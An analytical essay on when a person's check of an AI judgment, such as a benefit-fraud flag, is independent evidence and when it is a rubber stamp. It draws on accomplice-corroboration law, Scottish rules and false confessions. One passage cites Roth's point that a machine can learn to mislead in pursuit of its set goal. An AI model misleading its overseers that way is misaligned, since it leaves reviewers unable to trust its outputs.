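# When a human check of an AI judgment is independent, and when it is a rubber stamp

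## What a second check is supposed to add

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system reaches a conclusion about a case and a person accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. Benefit offices, hospitals, lenders and police forces use versions of this process. Usually the person sees the system's recommendation and then decides whether to accept it, an order that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a study of decision aids, calls "AI-first". In a "human-first" order, the person must commit to a provisional answer before seeing any recommendation.

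A decision counts as human once a person has approved it, and that can matter in law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in automated systems, reads as requiring a human to take part. Human approval also matters in public argument. When journalists asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about its fraud-detection model, a spokesperson replied that "real people always make the final call", as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Such an assurance implies that someone answers for the decision and that two separate sources looked at the case and agreed. The second is a claim about evidence, and it can be false even when someone does answer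 for the decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes developers for offering human review as protection against system error with little examination of what the review consists of.

An *AI judgment* is a conclusion an AI system reaches about a particular case, such as a match, a diagnosis, a fraud flag or a grade. A *second check* is a person's later confirmation or rejection of that judgment. *Corroboration* is evidence from another source that supports a claim already made by a first source. An *independent check* is one whose result does not depend on the first source's answer, information or choices, so its agreement adds evidence if the checker has some skill. A *rubber stamp* is a check that would have ended in agreement whether or not the first judgment was right, which can happen even when the checker is careful. Many real checks fall somewhere between the two.

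### An invented benefit office

In this invented example, a benefit office runs a tool that reads every claim and flags some as fraudulent. A flag alone does not stop a payment. A caseworker must first open the claim and press "confirm" or "reject".

One claimant, Ms Doyle, receives £200 on the first of each month from a man at another address. The tool treats the deposits as undeclared earnings and flags her claim, but the man is her brother, who is paying back a loan. The caseworker presses "confirm" and her benefit payments stop. Whether the office now has two reasons to think Ms Doyle committed fraud, or only one, depends on how much the caseworker's check shared with the tool's judgment. The log doesn't show this, because it records the same click whatever the caseworker did beforehand. The check could have shared four things with the judgment: the answer, the information, the choice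 of case, and the interest or authority behind the decision.

Seeing an AI's answer first can sway the person checking it. A caseworker opens a claim and sees a red banner that reads "fraud: 91% likely". She reads the bank statement with that figure in mind, and regular deposits from a man start to look like wages. This pull of an earlier answer on a later judgment is called *anchoring*. At the extreme, she does not read the statement at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), holds that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

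A check can still be useful when the reviewer has seen the AI's answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared assisted and unassisted reviewers of default judgments, which are court rulings against a defendant who never answered the suit. The assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right. Reviewers who see the AI's answer may depend on it, and someone has to measure how large that risk is in a given office.

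Now suppose the office removes the banner. The caseworker reviews Ms Doyle's claim without seeing the tool's conclusion, reads the same bank statement the tool read, and also concludes that Ms Doyle has undeclared earnings. The caseworker hasn't copied the tool, but both were misled because the statement does not show why the man pays. A second reading helps catch mistakes in reading a document, but it doesn't help when the document itself is misleading. A phone call to the brother, or a letter about the loan, would add information the tool never had.

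In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a court case in which the check used an independent source. One side in Arbuckle v Tanner filed AI-generated transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's name and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, compared it with the filed version and found 39 discrepancies. Even careful rereading of the filed version would have been a poor way to find them.

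Shared information is a worse problem when the caseworker reads only the tool's summary ("regular wage-like payments, undeclared") and writes it into her reasons as though she had found it herself. This is *contamination*, in which the second source repeats what it got from the first as if it were its own finding. The result is what *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for judging work that people produce with AI, calls "evidential dependence", which means that a claim rests on the originating AI's assurance. To remedy this, the framework requires that a reviewer be able to check the grounds of each important claim without relying on that assurance.

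The effect of the tool's choice of cases is easier to miss. Say the office has 80,000 claims and the tool picks 400, including Ms Doyle's because her deposits resemble wages. A caseworker who then finds that the deposits resemble wages has rediscovered the tool's reason for choosing the claim. This is *selection dependence*, which arises when the first source chooses what the second source is shown. Hiding the tool's score does not remove it, because the caseworker may still see only people the tool picked for looking guilty. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to pick which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, staff should review, with staff making all the decisions.

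Finally, interest and authority can compromise a check. The caseworker thinks the deposits are probably innocent, but her manager counts confirmed flags towards her target and wants a written defence of every rejection, so she presses "confirm". The pressure changes what she reports, even though her private opinion may be independent. The EDPS gives two real cases. Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019. Staff were responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices, but many let them through without proper review under targets that rewarded volume.

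The pressure can also fall on the reviewer's employer. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that most US states whose food-assistance payments have an error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the benefits themselves, and that states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI tools that flag problem cases. This gives the state that employs the reviewer a stake in the result, but it is a weaker example than the Polish one. The error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so the incentive does not simply reward agreement with a flag.

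### The nearest real arrangement

No British office works quite like the invented one. Ministers told MPs in a written answer in October 2026 that the DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It does use a model to score requests for advances, the repayable sums people can draw before their first Universal Credit payment. The department paid 1.4 million of these in 2024–25. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, requests scored as high-risk go to an employee, who reviews "all available and relevant information" and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group.

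This is *blind review*, review by a person who has not been told the first answer, and it deals well with the shared answer. The control cases also help somewhat with selection, because a request's arrival on the desk no longer marks it as suspect, but the other requests are still there because they look suspicious. The model's use of live claim data and the employee's ability to look further help with information, but the department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. If those outcomes include the decisions of earlier caseworkers, as seems likely, the model may have learned their habits, and a present caseworker with the same habits will agree with it for reasons unrelated to fraud.

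Some evidence suggests that employees do more than rubber-stamp the model's referrals. The DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that the model referred people in some age groups more often, while employees refused a smaller share of those referrals. If employees had simply refused every referral, the refusal rate would have been 100 percent for every age group. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a similar design in a DWP algorithm that the group investigated for three years. Caseworkers saw no score and received a random mix of high- and low-risk cases. Foxglove had set out to bring a legal challenge, but it concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of the caseworkers' reviews.

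### Independence, care and competence

People who write about oversight tend to ask for qualities other than independence. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the operator needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are sensible, but a caseworker could meet all four and her check could still be far from independent. Suppose she has an override button, the tool's full reasons, a supportive manager and a real wish to be fair to Ms Doyle. She sees the banner, then spends forty minutes carefully reading the same bank statement that misled the tool.

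The usual remedies for carelessness therefore miss part of the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that case-by-case human control "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". That is no doubt true, but a lighter caseload doesn't remove the banner. Longer forms may help even less. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on how people delegate work to AI agents, warns that a form is just "a stamp with more boxes" if nobody checks its fields.

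A check can also be independent of the tool and still be bad. A trainee in another building might receive Ms Doyle's claim, picked at random and with no flag, and telephone the brother, who explains about the loan. If the trainee does not know the rules and thinks a loan repayment counts as earnings, she will still write "fraud". A caseworker who tossed a coin would be even more independent, but her agreement would be no evidence that the tool was right. How strongly agreement supports the tool's judgment depends on how independent the checker is and how well she tells fraud from innocence. Probability theory can put figures on both.

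A dependent check can be worth having for other reasons. The reviewer may catch a flag on a claimant who died last year, and Ms Doyle has a named person to complain to. But if the reviewer agrees with the AI, the office still can't treat her guilt as having been established twice.

### Why the law of evidence, and where it fits badly

Courts faced this problem long before computers. An accomplice who testifies against someone else may be buying leniency, so many legal systems have wanted more than his word. Some distrust any lone witness. A Dutch judge may not find a charge proved on one person's testimony, and Scottish prosecutors generally need two independent sources. But a second witness adds little if he learned the story from the first, so judges have had to work out when a second source really supports a suspect one. Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) suggests that lawmakers could extend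 corroboration rules to machines, for instance by requiring a second program's opinion. In the Hillary prosecution in New York, two DNA programs disagreed on whether the defendant was a likely contributor to a sample, and Roth argues that such a rule would have ended the case before trial. Whoever chooses the second source can also undermine its value. By Roth's account, the district attorney had shopped around until she found a program that included the defendant.

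The analogy is weak partly because an accomplice has a motive to shift blame and a fraud tool does not. Roth grants that a machine has no character for dishonesty, but points out that its makers can build falsehood into it, as Volkswagen engineers did with software that reported misleading emissions figures during tests. Roth adds that a machine can also learn to mislead when that serves the goal its makers set. Still, an ordinary fraud tool is more likely to make a mistake than to mislead. The parts of accomplice law concerned with a reason to lie will therefore not apply well to such tools, but the parts concerned with where the second source got its information should apply almost unchanged.

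The other weakness of the accomplice comparison is that an office can measure a tool's error rate. It can do something close to testing the tool on a thousand cases whose answers are already known, which nobody can do with an accomplice. An office that knew its flags were right 99 times in 100 might reasonably ask whether a second check was worth a caseworker's time. But measuring the error rate requires a standard of truth, and that standard is often the human check itself. The DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee goes on to refuse the payment. Its finding that the model is around three times as effective as random selection compares employees' decisions on the model's referrals with their decisions on the control group. Those figures are informative because the employees do not know which group a request belongs to. If they had seen the flags and followed them, the model would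 have appeared to make no mistakes. An office that wants to drop independent checks because its tool's error rate is low therefore has to keep some of them to know what the rate is.

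## What courts require of evidence that supports an accomplice

An accomplice is someone who took part in the crime he testifies about. Prosecutors want his evidence because he was there, but that is also part of the risk. He can use his testimony to get leniency, and he can protect a friend by naming another man in the friend's place. Because he knows what happened, most of his story will check out even if he lies about who was with him. Lord Abinger told an English jury in R v Farler in 1837 that a guilty man can always relate the facts of the case, so confirming those facts is no corroboration at all unless it also identifies the people involved.

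A Roman imperial law of 334 barred judges from accepting the evidence of only one witness, and lawyers later summarized this as *unus testis, nullus testis*, "one witness, no witness". Scotland's highest criminal court, the High Court of Justiciary, outlines the later history in *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023). After the Church abolished trial by ordeal in 1215, human judges had to decide cases previously left to God. Few people trusted them to do it, and lawyers across mainland Europe came to require either a confession or two witnesses. The rule took hold in Scotland but had little influence on jury trial in England. English judges instead warned juries that it was dangerous to convict on an accomplice's word alone, but juries could still convict after hearing the warning.

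Because of the warning, judges had to define what counted as support. In *R v Baskerville* (1916), Lord Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, required "independent testimony" that linked, or tended to link, the accused to the crime. The support had to come from a source other than the accomplice, and it had to concern the accused's part in the crime as well as the fact that a crime took place. The High Court of Australia had not imposed the second requirement in 1911, when it accepted substantial support on any material part of the case, even if that support did not implicate the accused. But Lord Reading's definition spread widely. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted it in *Hubin v. The King* (1927), and courts in Singapore and Malaysia also followed it.

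### The stricter New York test

New York's Criminal Procedure Law bars conviction on an accomplice's testimony without other evidence "tending to connect the defendant with the commission" of the offence. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, applied this rule in *People v. Hudson* (1980), a case about the robbery of a grocery in Albany. Timothy Hudson was in the shop when two men robbed it at gunpoint, and he presented himself as a frightened customer. The robbers later told police that Hudson had planned the robbery with them, supplied the gun and gone in first to draw the owner to the back of the shop by asking for toilet paper.

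The prosecution offered three pieces of supporting evidence. Hudson had looked through police photographs that included both robbers and recognized neither. He was staying at 9 Wilkins Avenue, where the robbers said they had divided the money with him. He had also behaved oddly in the shop.

The judges set aside everything the accomplices had said and looked at what was left. Without the robbers' word, nothing showed that Hudson knew them, so neither his failure to recognize their pictures nor the address, 9 Wilkins Avenue, meant anything. These facts had meaning only because of the accomplices' story, so using them to support that story would be to "rely on a bootstrap". Hudson's conduct was different because the shop's owner had seen it himself. Hudson had stood two feet from a stack of toilet paper and asked where the toilet paper was. He took the owner's wallet from his pocket as soon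 as the gunman told him to. Then he followed the robbers outside and warned two teenagers not to chase them because the gun was loaded, which an innocent customer could only have guessed. Each detail might be innocent, but the judges thought the details together tended to connect him with the robbery, and upheld the conviction.

The strict test requires some evidence, which can be quite weak, that would still raise suspicion if the accomplices had never spoken. It doesn't require a second witness who saw the defendant commit the crime.

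### Evidence that fits the story

Thirty years later the same court relaxed the test. *People v Reome* (2010) concerned the rape of a woman by four men who had offered her a lift in Syracuse. One of them, Andrew Hilborn, testified for the prosecution and named the others as Scott MacDonald, Santino Buccina and Nathan Reome. DNA tied all of them except Reome to the crime. The victim confirmed nearly everything Hilborn described, including where each man sat, the order of the attacks and a conversation about a rest stop on the drive back. She could not identify any of the four, so Hilborn was the only witness to place Reome in the car.

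Judge Smith, writing for six of the seven judges, began by leaving out Hilborn's testimony, as *Hudson* required. The remaining evidence showed that Reome was a friend of MacDonald's and had exchanged 31 calls with Buccina over three days around the rape. Reome was the only one of the four men with dirty blond hair. The victim had once described an attacker that way, but she later withdrew the description and said the police had pressed her for details. When an officer told Reome he wanted to talk about a rape investigation, Reome turned pale and shaky. Smith called this evidence "unimposing" and left open whether it was enough.

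He could leave that open because the majority also counted *harmonizing evidence*, meaning evidence that fits an accomplice's story but does not point to the accused without it. Smith gave two main reasons. First, the statute does not contain the words "without reference to the accomplice's testimony", so it does not require courts to set that testimony aside. Second, the court had counted such evidence since 1921, when it held that trifling matters of time and place could "harmonize" with an accomplice's narrative closely enough to connect the accused with the crime. In a later murder case, it relied on the position of a body and its gunshot wounds because they matched an accomplice's description. The majority therefore overruled this part of *Hudson*, although Smith added that independent evidence generally deserves more weight.

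Smith accepted that some harmonizing evidence is worthless. His example was an accomplice who places the crime beside a tree in Central Park. The prosecution gains nothing by proving that the tree exists, because it would be there whether the defendant was guilty or not, and an accomplice inventing the story could easily have known about it.

The phone records were better evidence. Hilborn said that he, Reome, Buccina and MacDonald had spent a long time together before they met the victim. Buccina and Reome usually called each other often, but they made no calls to each other in the hours before the victim got into the car. This fits Hilborn's account, because people in the same car have little reason to call each other. If Hilborn was lying about Reome, Smith wrote, "he was lucky that the cell phone records matched his testimony".

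This is the majority's best point. The silence between the two phones means little until Hilborn supplies the claim that the men were together, but it does then bear on the disputed fact, because it would have been somewhat less likely if Reome had been elsewhere. How much less likely is hard to say, since friends can easily go several hours without calling. The match also counts only if Hilborn had not learned of the phone records before he settled his story, which the majority did not discuss. (Police who reveal details to a suspect cause the same trouble with confessions.)

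The majority's reliance on the victim's account and the DNA is harder to defend. Smith thought they gave strong reason to believe that Hilborn's description was "very largely true". No doubt it was, but Hilborn's own DNA already showed that he had taken part, so he would have known who sat where and what the men talked about whether or not the man on the victim's right was Reome. The matching details refute the theory that Hilborn invented the whole night, but they do little to rule out that he put Reome in another man's seat, which is the danger Lord Abinger had described. Smith acknowledged that Hilborn might have told the truth about everything except Reome, and said it was for the jury to weigh that possibility.

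Judge Jones dissented, writing that none of the victim's details connected Reome with the crime. The prosecution had argued that Hilborn was right about three of the four men and so was probably right about the fourth, but one of those three was Hilborn himself. The missing DNA would normally help a defendant in a sexual-offence case, but prosecutors explained it away with Hilborn's statement that he had given Reome a condom. Jones also noted that Hilborn had lied at first about some details, and that at the time of the trial he was in a psychiatric unit and hearing voices. A witness in that state might be eager to please prosecutors and easy for police to influence. In Jones's view, the rule was meant to make the state find evidence that did not depend on such a witness.

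Three years later, the choice between the two tests decided *People v Rodriguez* (2013). A jury had convicted Reyes Rodriguez of robbery and conspiracy, mainly on the testimony of accomplices. The Court of Appeals said that the supporting evidence would have been enough under *Reome*. But the trial came before that decision, and the judge had told the jury, without objection from the prosecution, that corroboration must be "truly independent" of the accomplices. The court therefore held the prosecution to the older test. The independent evidence showed, at most, that Rodriguez had driven a minivan of the same colour as a car used in some of the crimes. The court reversed the conviction and dismissed the indictment.

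### Sources that cannot support themselves

Courts have held that a witness's earlier statement cannot corroborate that same witness's testimony. In *R v Whitehead* (1929), an English sexual-offence case, Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, said that a girl's earlier complaint could not corroborate her testimony, because otherwise she could produce twenty-five corroborations by telling her story twenty-five times. Ireland's Court of Criminal Appeal took a similar view in *People (Attorney General) v Cradden* (1956). It held that an earlier complaint could show that the victim had been consistent, but was not evidence that what she complained of had happened.

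Accomplices who agree with each other raise a related problem. Both may have seen the crime, but they may also share an interest and have had time to settle on a story. In *Hudson* the judges struck out the testimony of both robbers together, so neither could support the other. That was prudent, because Roger Nelson gave the police a statement on the day of his arrest, and Henry Edge offered his own the next day, after learning that Nelson had talked.

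A flat ban on accomplices supporting one another can still exclude good evidence. Suppose police arrest two robbers in different cities and question them separately, and both describe the same odd detail about a third man whom neither has a reason to harm. Their agreement would be hard to explain unless the detail were true. The value of the second account depends on how it came about, and Canadian law now takes roughly this approach.

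In *R. v. Vetrovec; R. v. Gaja* (1982), a heroin case, the Supreme Court of Canada disapproved Baskerville and abolished the compulsory warning about accomplices. An accomplice became a witness like any other, and the trial judge could decide whether the jury needed a warning. A jury that is warned should look for evidence from another source tending to show that the suspect witness is telling the truth about the accused's guilt. The court returned to the content of the warning in *R. v. Khela (G.S.)* (2009). Two men convicted of murder complained that the trial judge had not told the jury that evidence confirming the testimony of two unsavoury witnesses had to be independent and material. According to York University's *Cautioning the Jury About Unsavoury Witnesses*, a commentary on the case, evidence is independent if its connection to the suspect witness has not tainted it, and material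 if it strengthens the jury's confidence in what he says, even if it does not implicate the accused.

*Corroboration and Dangerous Evidence*, a Canadian text, describes R v B(G), in which the Supreme Court of Canada considered a statute that required a child's evidence to be supported by evidence that "implicates the accused". The judges held that independent support for the child's testimony was enough, even if it did not implicate anyone.

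So Canada is closer to *Reome* than to *Hudson* on what the confirming evidence must show. The idea of taint is useful because it covers a second witness who has read the first one's statement. A court that only counted people would count him, since he is a separate person with a separate memory, but under the Canadian test his evidence is suspect because of what he read.

### Scotland and the two-witness rule

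Scots law requires corroboration in nearly every criminal case, however honest the witness. The prosecution must have support from a second source both that somebody committed the crime and that it was the accused. The judge checks for this support before the jury considers how good the evidence is, and acquits the accused if it is missing.

Such a rule would make it almost impossible to prosecute a man who abuses one victim at a time in private. Judges addressed this with the Moorov doctrine, named after a Glasgow draper. In 1930 Samuel Moorov faced 21 charges of assault and sexual assault against 19 women who worked for him, and for most of the charges the only evidence was the woman's own testimony. The appeal court allowed the women to corroborate one another, although each described a different incident. For the doctrine to apply, the crimes must be close enough in time, character and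 circumstance to form a single course of conduct. The reasoning is that several women are very unlikely to make similar false accusations separately. This depends on the women being independent of one another, because if they had agreed on the accusation beforehand, the similarity would not be a coincidence.

In *CLB*, seven judges relaxed what may count as a second source. A woman in Inverness said that a neighbour had raped her in his flat. Other people saw her immediately afterwards, crying and screaming that she had been raped. Under the previous law, her distress could support her evidence that she had not consented but could not, on its own, support her evidence of penetration. The judges abolished that distinction. They held that supporting facts need only "confirm or support" an eyewitness and need not point to the crime on their own. The change resembles the move from *Hudson* to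 *Reome*, but the evidence was better than most of what New York had admitted, because other people saw the woman's distress for themselves and it would have been much less likely if nothing had happened in the flat.

The court went further in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024). In one of the two trials behind the decision, two passers-by in Edinburgh had found a woman crying at a bus stop, muddy and without shoes, and she told them she had been raped. The court had to decide whether a statement made soon after a crime could corroborate the speaker's later testimony, even without visible distress, and whether it could also corroborate her identification of the attacker. Eight of the nine judges answered yes to both. They reasoned that a statement made before there was time to invent anything is a fact about the event, and that the person who heard it is a separate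 source. Lord Hewart's twenty-five repetitions would still not count as corroboration, because a story retold later, with time to think, is not a reaction to the crime.

Lady Paton agreed that such a statement could help prove the crime but not who committed it. She imagined a petrol-station employee who runs out to a customer late at night, distraught, and shouts that a local man called Peter Smith has robbed him at gunpoint. The open till and missing money amply support his claim that there was a robbery. But he has honestly mistaken the robber for Smith, who looks similar. Smith has no alibi, and the police find nothing to link him to the robbery. The customer can swear to what the employee shouted, but he never saw the robber's face. Lady Paton wrote that the employee is therefore the only source for the robber's identity.

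Lord Boyd replied that it would be illogical to treat half of a statement as corroboration and ignore the rest. In sexual cases, he added, the victim usually knows the attacker, and a name given at once may be more reliable than an identification made later. A prompt statement protects well against later invention and fading memory, but not against a mistake made at the moment of seeing, which was Lady Paton's concern. Her argument is more useful for AI judgments, where error is a bigger worry than invention. A caseworker who accurately reports what the tool found is in the same position as the customer on the forecourt.

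### The case against corroboration rules

Corroboration rules do serious harm when a crime has only one witness, as rape usually does. English judges once had to warn juries about complainants in sexual cases much as they did about accomplices, which in effect treated reporting a rape as grounds for suspicion. Parliament abolished the compulsory warnings for both groups in 1994. Under the Court of Appeal's 1995 guidance in *R v Makanjuola*, the judge decides whether something about the particular witness calls for caution. The Scottish judges in *CLB* likewise rejected what they called the false notion that women and children are less credible than men.

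The rules also became too complicated to use. In *Vetrovec* the Canadian judges called the law of corroboration "unduly and unnecessarily complex and technical". In *CLB* the Scottish judges complained that even very experienced judges had misdirected juries in sexual cases, which led to acquittals on appeal. The jury in *CLB* had returned a verdict of not proven, a form of acquittal, and the appeal judges thought the complicated directions on distress might have contributed to it. Another objection is that a rule covering all accomplices includes some who are truthful and leaves out the many liars who are not accomplices.

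Scotland has debated abolishing its corroboration rule altogether. Lord Carloway, who later led the court in both recent decisions, recommended abolition in a 2011 review. Most judges opposed him, and the government shelved the plan in 2015, but by 2022 about two thirds of Scottish judges supported abolition when consulted. The Law Society of Scotland's *Solicitors concerned at court's ruling on corroboration* (2024) warned that the latest change would probably have far-reaching consequences. Lady Paton pointed out that other countries have protections that Scotland lacked, such as unanimous juries, so a rule that one system can safely drop may still be needed in another.

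Most of this criticism concerns when a court should insist on corroboration. It is a much weaker objection to the courts' account of what corroboration is. The same distinction applies to AI. A hospital might sensibly act on a tool's warning about a scan even if no second source can confirm it, because delay could be fatal. But it would be a mistake to record that a doctor had confirmed the finding if the doctor only read the warning.

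### Two questions for an AI judgment

Under these cases, someone checking an AI judgment should first ask whether the supporting evidence would lead to the same conclusion without that judgment. This is the *Hudson* exercise, but it needs one adjustment. An accomplice's story comes from having been at the crime, so a phone record he has never seen is new evidence. A fraud tool, though, bases its judgment on documents. In the invented benefit office, Ms Doyle's bank statement would look just as much like a record of wages if the tool had never flagged her claim, but the statement was already one of the tool's inputs. The caseworker therefore has to set aside the tool's inputs as well as its conclusion.

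The second question is whether the evidence bears on the disputed conclusion or only on surrounding details. The caseworker might phone the bank and confirm that £200 arrives on the first of each month from a man at another address. This is like confirming the seating in the car. Nobody disputes the payments, and they would look the same whether the man was Ms Doyle's employer or her brother.

Harmonizing evidence is harder to judge. Suppose an official visited Ms Doyle on two weekday mornings and found her out. The visits don't show that she has a job, but they fit the tool's claim that she does. Under *Hudson* the caseworker would ignore them. Under *Reome* she could count them, but she would have to ask how likely it is that Ms Doyle would have been out both times if she had no job. That is fairly likely, because people go out in the morning for all sorts of reasons. A payroll record from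 the man's business with Ms Doyle's name on it would satisfy both tests, provided the tool had not already read it.

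## How confessions are corroborated, and how supplied details defeat the test

A suspect who confesses in a police station may know about the crime only because the police told him, whereas an accomplice knows about it because he took part. Courts have long distrusted confessions, though mostly for other reasons. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that police can be overzealous and that a suspect under strain may say untrue things. The suspect also speaks without an oath or cross-examination. American courts therefore generally refuse to convict on an out-of-court confession alone, but they have disagreed about what must support it.

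### Proof that a crime happened

Under the *corpus delicti* rule (Latin for "body of the crime"), a court cannot convict anyone of a crime unless the prosecution proves, with more than a confession, that the crime took place. In a theft case, the "body" is proof that property is missing because someone stole it. The rule protects a man who confesses to killing a neighbour who later turns up alive.

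Requiring proof that the crime happened does not protect a man who confesses to a real murder that someone else committed. Garrett, in *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), studied forty Americans who had confessed to rapes and murders and whom DNA tests later cleared. The rule would not have protected any of them, because all the crimes had happened. That is partly because Garrett selected cases in which DNA had cleared the suspect, which is possible only if a real attacker left some behind.

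### Evidence that the confession is true

Opper supplied goggles for US Air Force survival kits. The Air Force rejected them in January 1951, then reversed the decision after one of its employees, Hollifield, argued for them. Opper later told the FBI that he had handed Hollifield $1,000 in Chicago on 14 April and another $200 about two weeks later. He insisted the money was a loan, so he had not confessed to a crime, but the payment was an essential part of the charge. The Supreme Court held that an admission of this kind needs corroboration just as a full confession does.

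The Supreme Court required "substantial independent evidence" tending to show that the statement was trustworthy, whereas some lower courts had required independent evidence of the entire corpus delicti. Records showed a call from Hollifield's home to Opper on 13 April, a return air ticket to Chicago in Hollifield's name for the next day, and a $1,000 cheque that Opper cashed on 16 April. These records were enough to support Opper's account of the payment. The government had to prove the rest of the offence, that Hollifield had helped with the goggles, without relying on Opper's statements.

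The *Opper* test checks whether outside evidence agrees with the confession, and it worked well in Opper's case. The call, the ticket and the cheque would have been evidence of a payment even if FBI agents had told him about all three before he spoke. But a confession can draw on evidence that exists independently of it. A bloodstained shirt at a murder scene is there whatever a suspect says about it, and it may not point to him. His correct description of the shirt supports his confession only if he did not hear about it from the police.

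### Details only the culprit could know

Scottish courts accept some confessions that come close to corroborating themselves. In *Manuel v. H. M. Advocate* (1958), a High Court of Justiciary case, Peter Manuel had confessed to a series of murders, including Isabelle Cooke's. He led police to the field where he had buried her and showed them where he had hidden one of her shoes. His counsel argued that these discoveries were too closely connected with the confession to support it. Lord Clyde, Scotland's senior judge, disagreed. He relied on an older writer, Alison, who gave the example of a suspected thief telling an officer which bush to search for the stolen goods. Alison still required separate proof of a crime.

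Lawyers now call this a *special knowledge* confession. The test is whether the suspect knows things that an innocent person would not. Manuel's knowledge was strong evidence because the police needed his help to find the body, so they could hardly have told him where it was.

Later Scottish cases went well beyond that. The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission (SCCRC), which can refer convictions back to the High Court, summarizes them in its *Submission Guidance* (2025). In *Wilson v HMA* (1987), the police already knew the details in the confession. They had shared them with the victim's family and friends, including the accused, and much of the information had appeared in the media. The court held that a jury could still decide whether the accused knew the details because he was guilty or because he had heard them. *Gilmour v HMA* (1982) allows a confession to go to the jury even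 if some of its details are wrong.

The *Gilmour* case appears to be that of Raymond Gilmour, who was jailed in 1982 for murdering sixteen-year-old Pamela Hastie. He had confessed twice and retracted both confessions. According to Hansard (1994), the record of UK parliamentary debates, the detective leading the investigation concluded after the first confession that Gilmour had no special knowledge of the murder. Appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2007. According to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Raymond Gilmour*, they heard psychological evidence that he was prone to confess falsely, and forensic evidence of a knife or other sharp object that neither confession had mentioned. If this is the same case, a rule that tolerates errors in confessions came from a case in which such errors should have been a warning.

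### How the details reach the suspect

Police can contaminate a confession by revealing what they already know about the crime. They have examined the scene and perhaps read the autopsy report before they question someone they believe is guilty, and they can give details away in their questions. Garrett describes the interrogation of David Vasquez, whose interrogators knew that the killer had tied the victim's hands with cord from her venetian blinds. When they asked Vasquez what he had used, he suggested ropes, then his belt, then a clothesline, until a detective told him about the blinds.

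Police can also reveal details of a crime by showing them to a suspect. Ada JoAnn Taylor, a suspect in a Nebraska murder, watched a video of the crime scene and read other suspects' statements. In 14 of the 38 cases for which Garrett obtained records, officers took the suspect to the scene. One of these suspects, Ronald Jones, testified that a detective had used the visit to tell him about the bloodstains and the stabbing.

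The suspect then repeats the details, sometimes to a different officer. By the trial, the first officer may have forgotten his leading question, and the second may never have known about it, so both can sincerely testify that the suspect volunteered the information. The prosecutor argues that the confession matches the scene so well that only the killer could have given it, when the match shows only that the suspect accurately repeated what the police had supplied.

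This can happen without anyone lying. Detective Jim Trainum wrote that he and his colleagues showed a suspect their evidence to convince her that the case was strong, and she later repeated it to them as a confession. They didn't usually videotape interrogations, but they had taped this one, and Trainum said they would never have discovered the mistake without the tape.

### Earl Washington's shirt

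Earl Washington, a farmhand with an intellectual disability, confessed to raping and murdering a woman in Culpeper, Virginia. When officers asked him open questions, he got the answers wrong. He said that the victim was black, when she was white, and that he had stabbed her a few times, when the killer had stabbed her dozens of times. He said he had seen nobody else in the apartment, although her two children were there. Officers drove him past her building several times, and he did not recognize it. When they asked him to point out her apartment, he chose the wrong end of the complex, and he agreed on the right one only after an officer pointed to it.

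The case against Washington rested largely on a shirt that police had found in the victim's bedroom and not made public. In his typed statement, he said that he had left a shirt there, that a patch was missing from the pocket, and that he had not wanted to wear it home because it had blood on it. The last detail seemed especially convincing because a laboratory had already cut out the stained cloth, so he could not have seen blood on the shirt the officers showed him. The officers testified that he had identified the shirt, and the prosecutor asked the jury how anyone could make all that up.

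Washington's confession would have passed all three tests. Someone had committed a murder, the shirt was physical evidence that supported what he said, and the police had kept the shirt secret. A federal appeals court later stressed that he had supplied such details "without prompting". He came within nine days of execution and spent eighteen years in prison before DNA tests cleared him, and another man later pleaded guilty.

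Almost ten years after the trial, Agent Wilmore, one of the two interrogators, told a state lawyer that he or his colleague must have mentioned the shirt first. That admission became known only when Washington sued. In 2006 a jury found that Wilmore had fabricated the confession and awarded Washington $2.25 million.

The lawsuit also revealed that Washington's statement contained the same error as an early police report. Washington said he had removed the victim's halter top, and the report described her as naked except for a halter top, but the clothing at the scene included a sundress and no halter top. Washington is unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, so the detail probably came from the police. A shared error is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct detail, because two people can independently get a fact right.

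### How common contamination was

Garrett found his forty cases among the first 250 people cleared by DNA after conviction in the United States. Law students coded the records under a fixed protocol, and Garrett reviewed their coding, though not blind. In 36 of the 38 cases with records, police reported that the suspect had given specific details of the crime. One of the two exceptions was Freddie Peacock, who had a mental disability and could say little more than "I did it". In 27 of the 38 cases, officers denied under oath that they had disclosed the facts. At least 28 suspects also contradicted the known facts, and prosecutors played down these mistakes.

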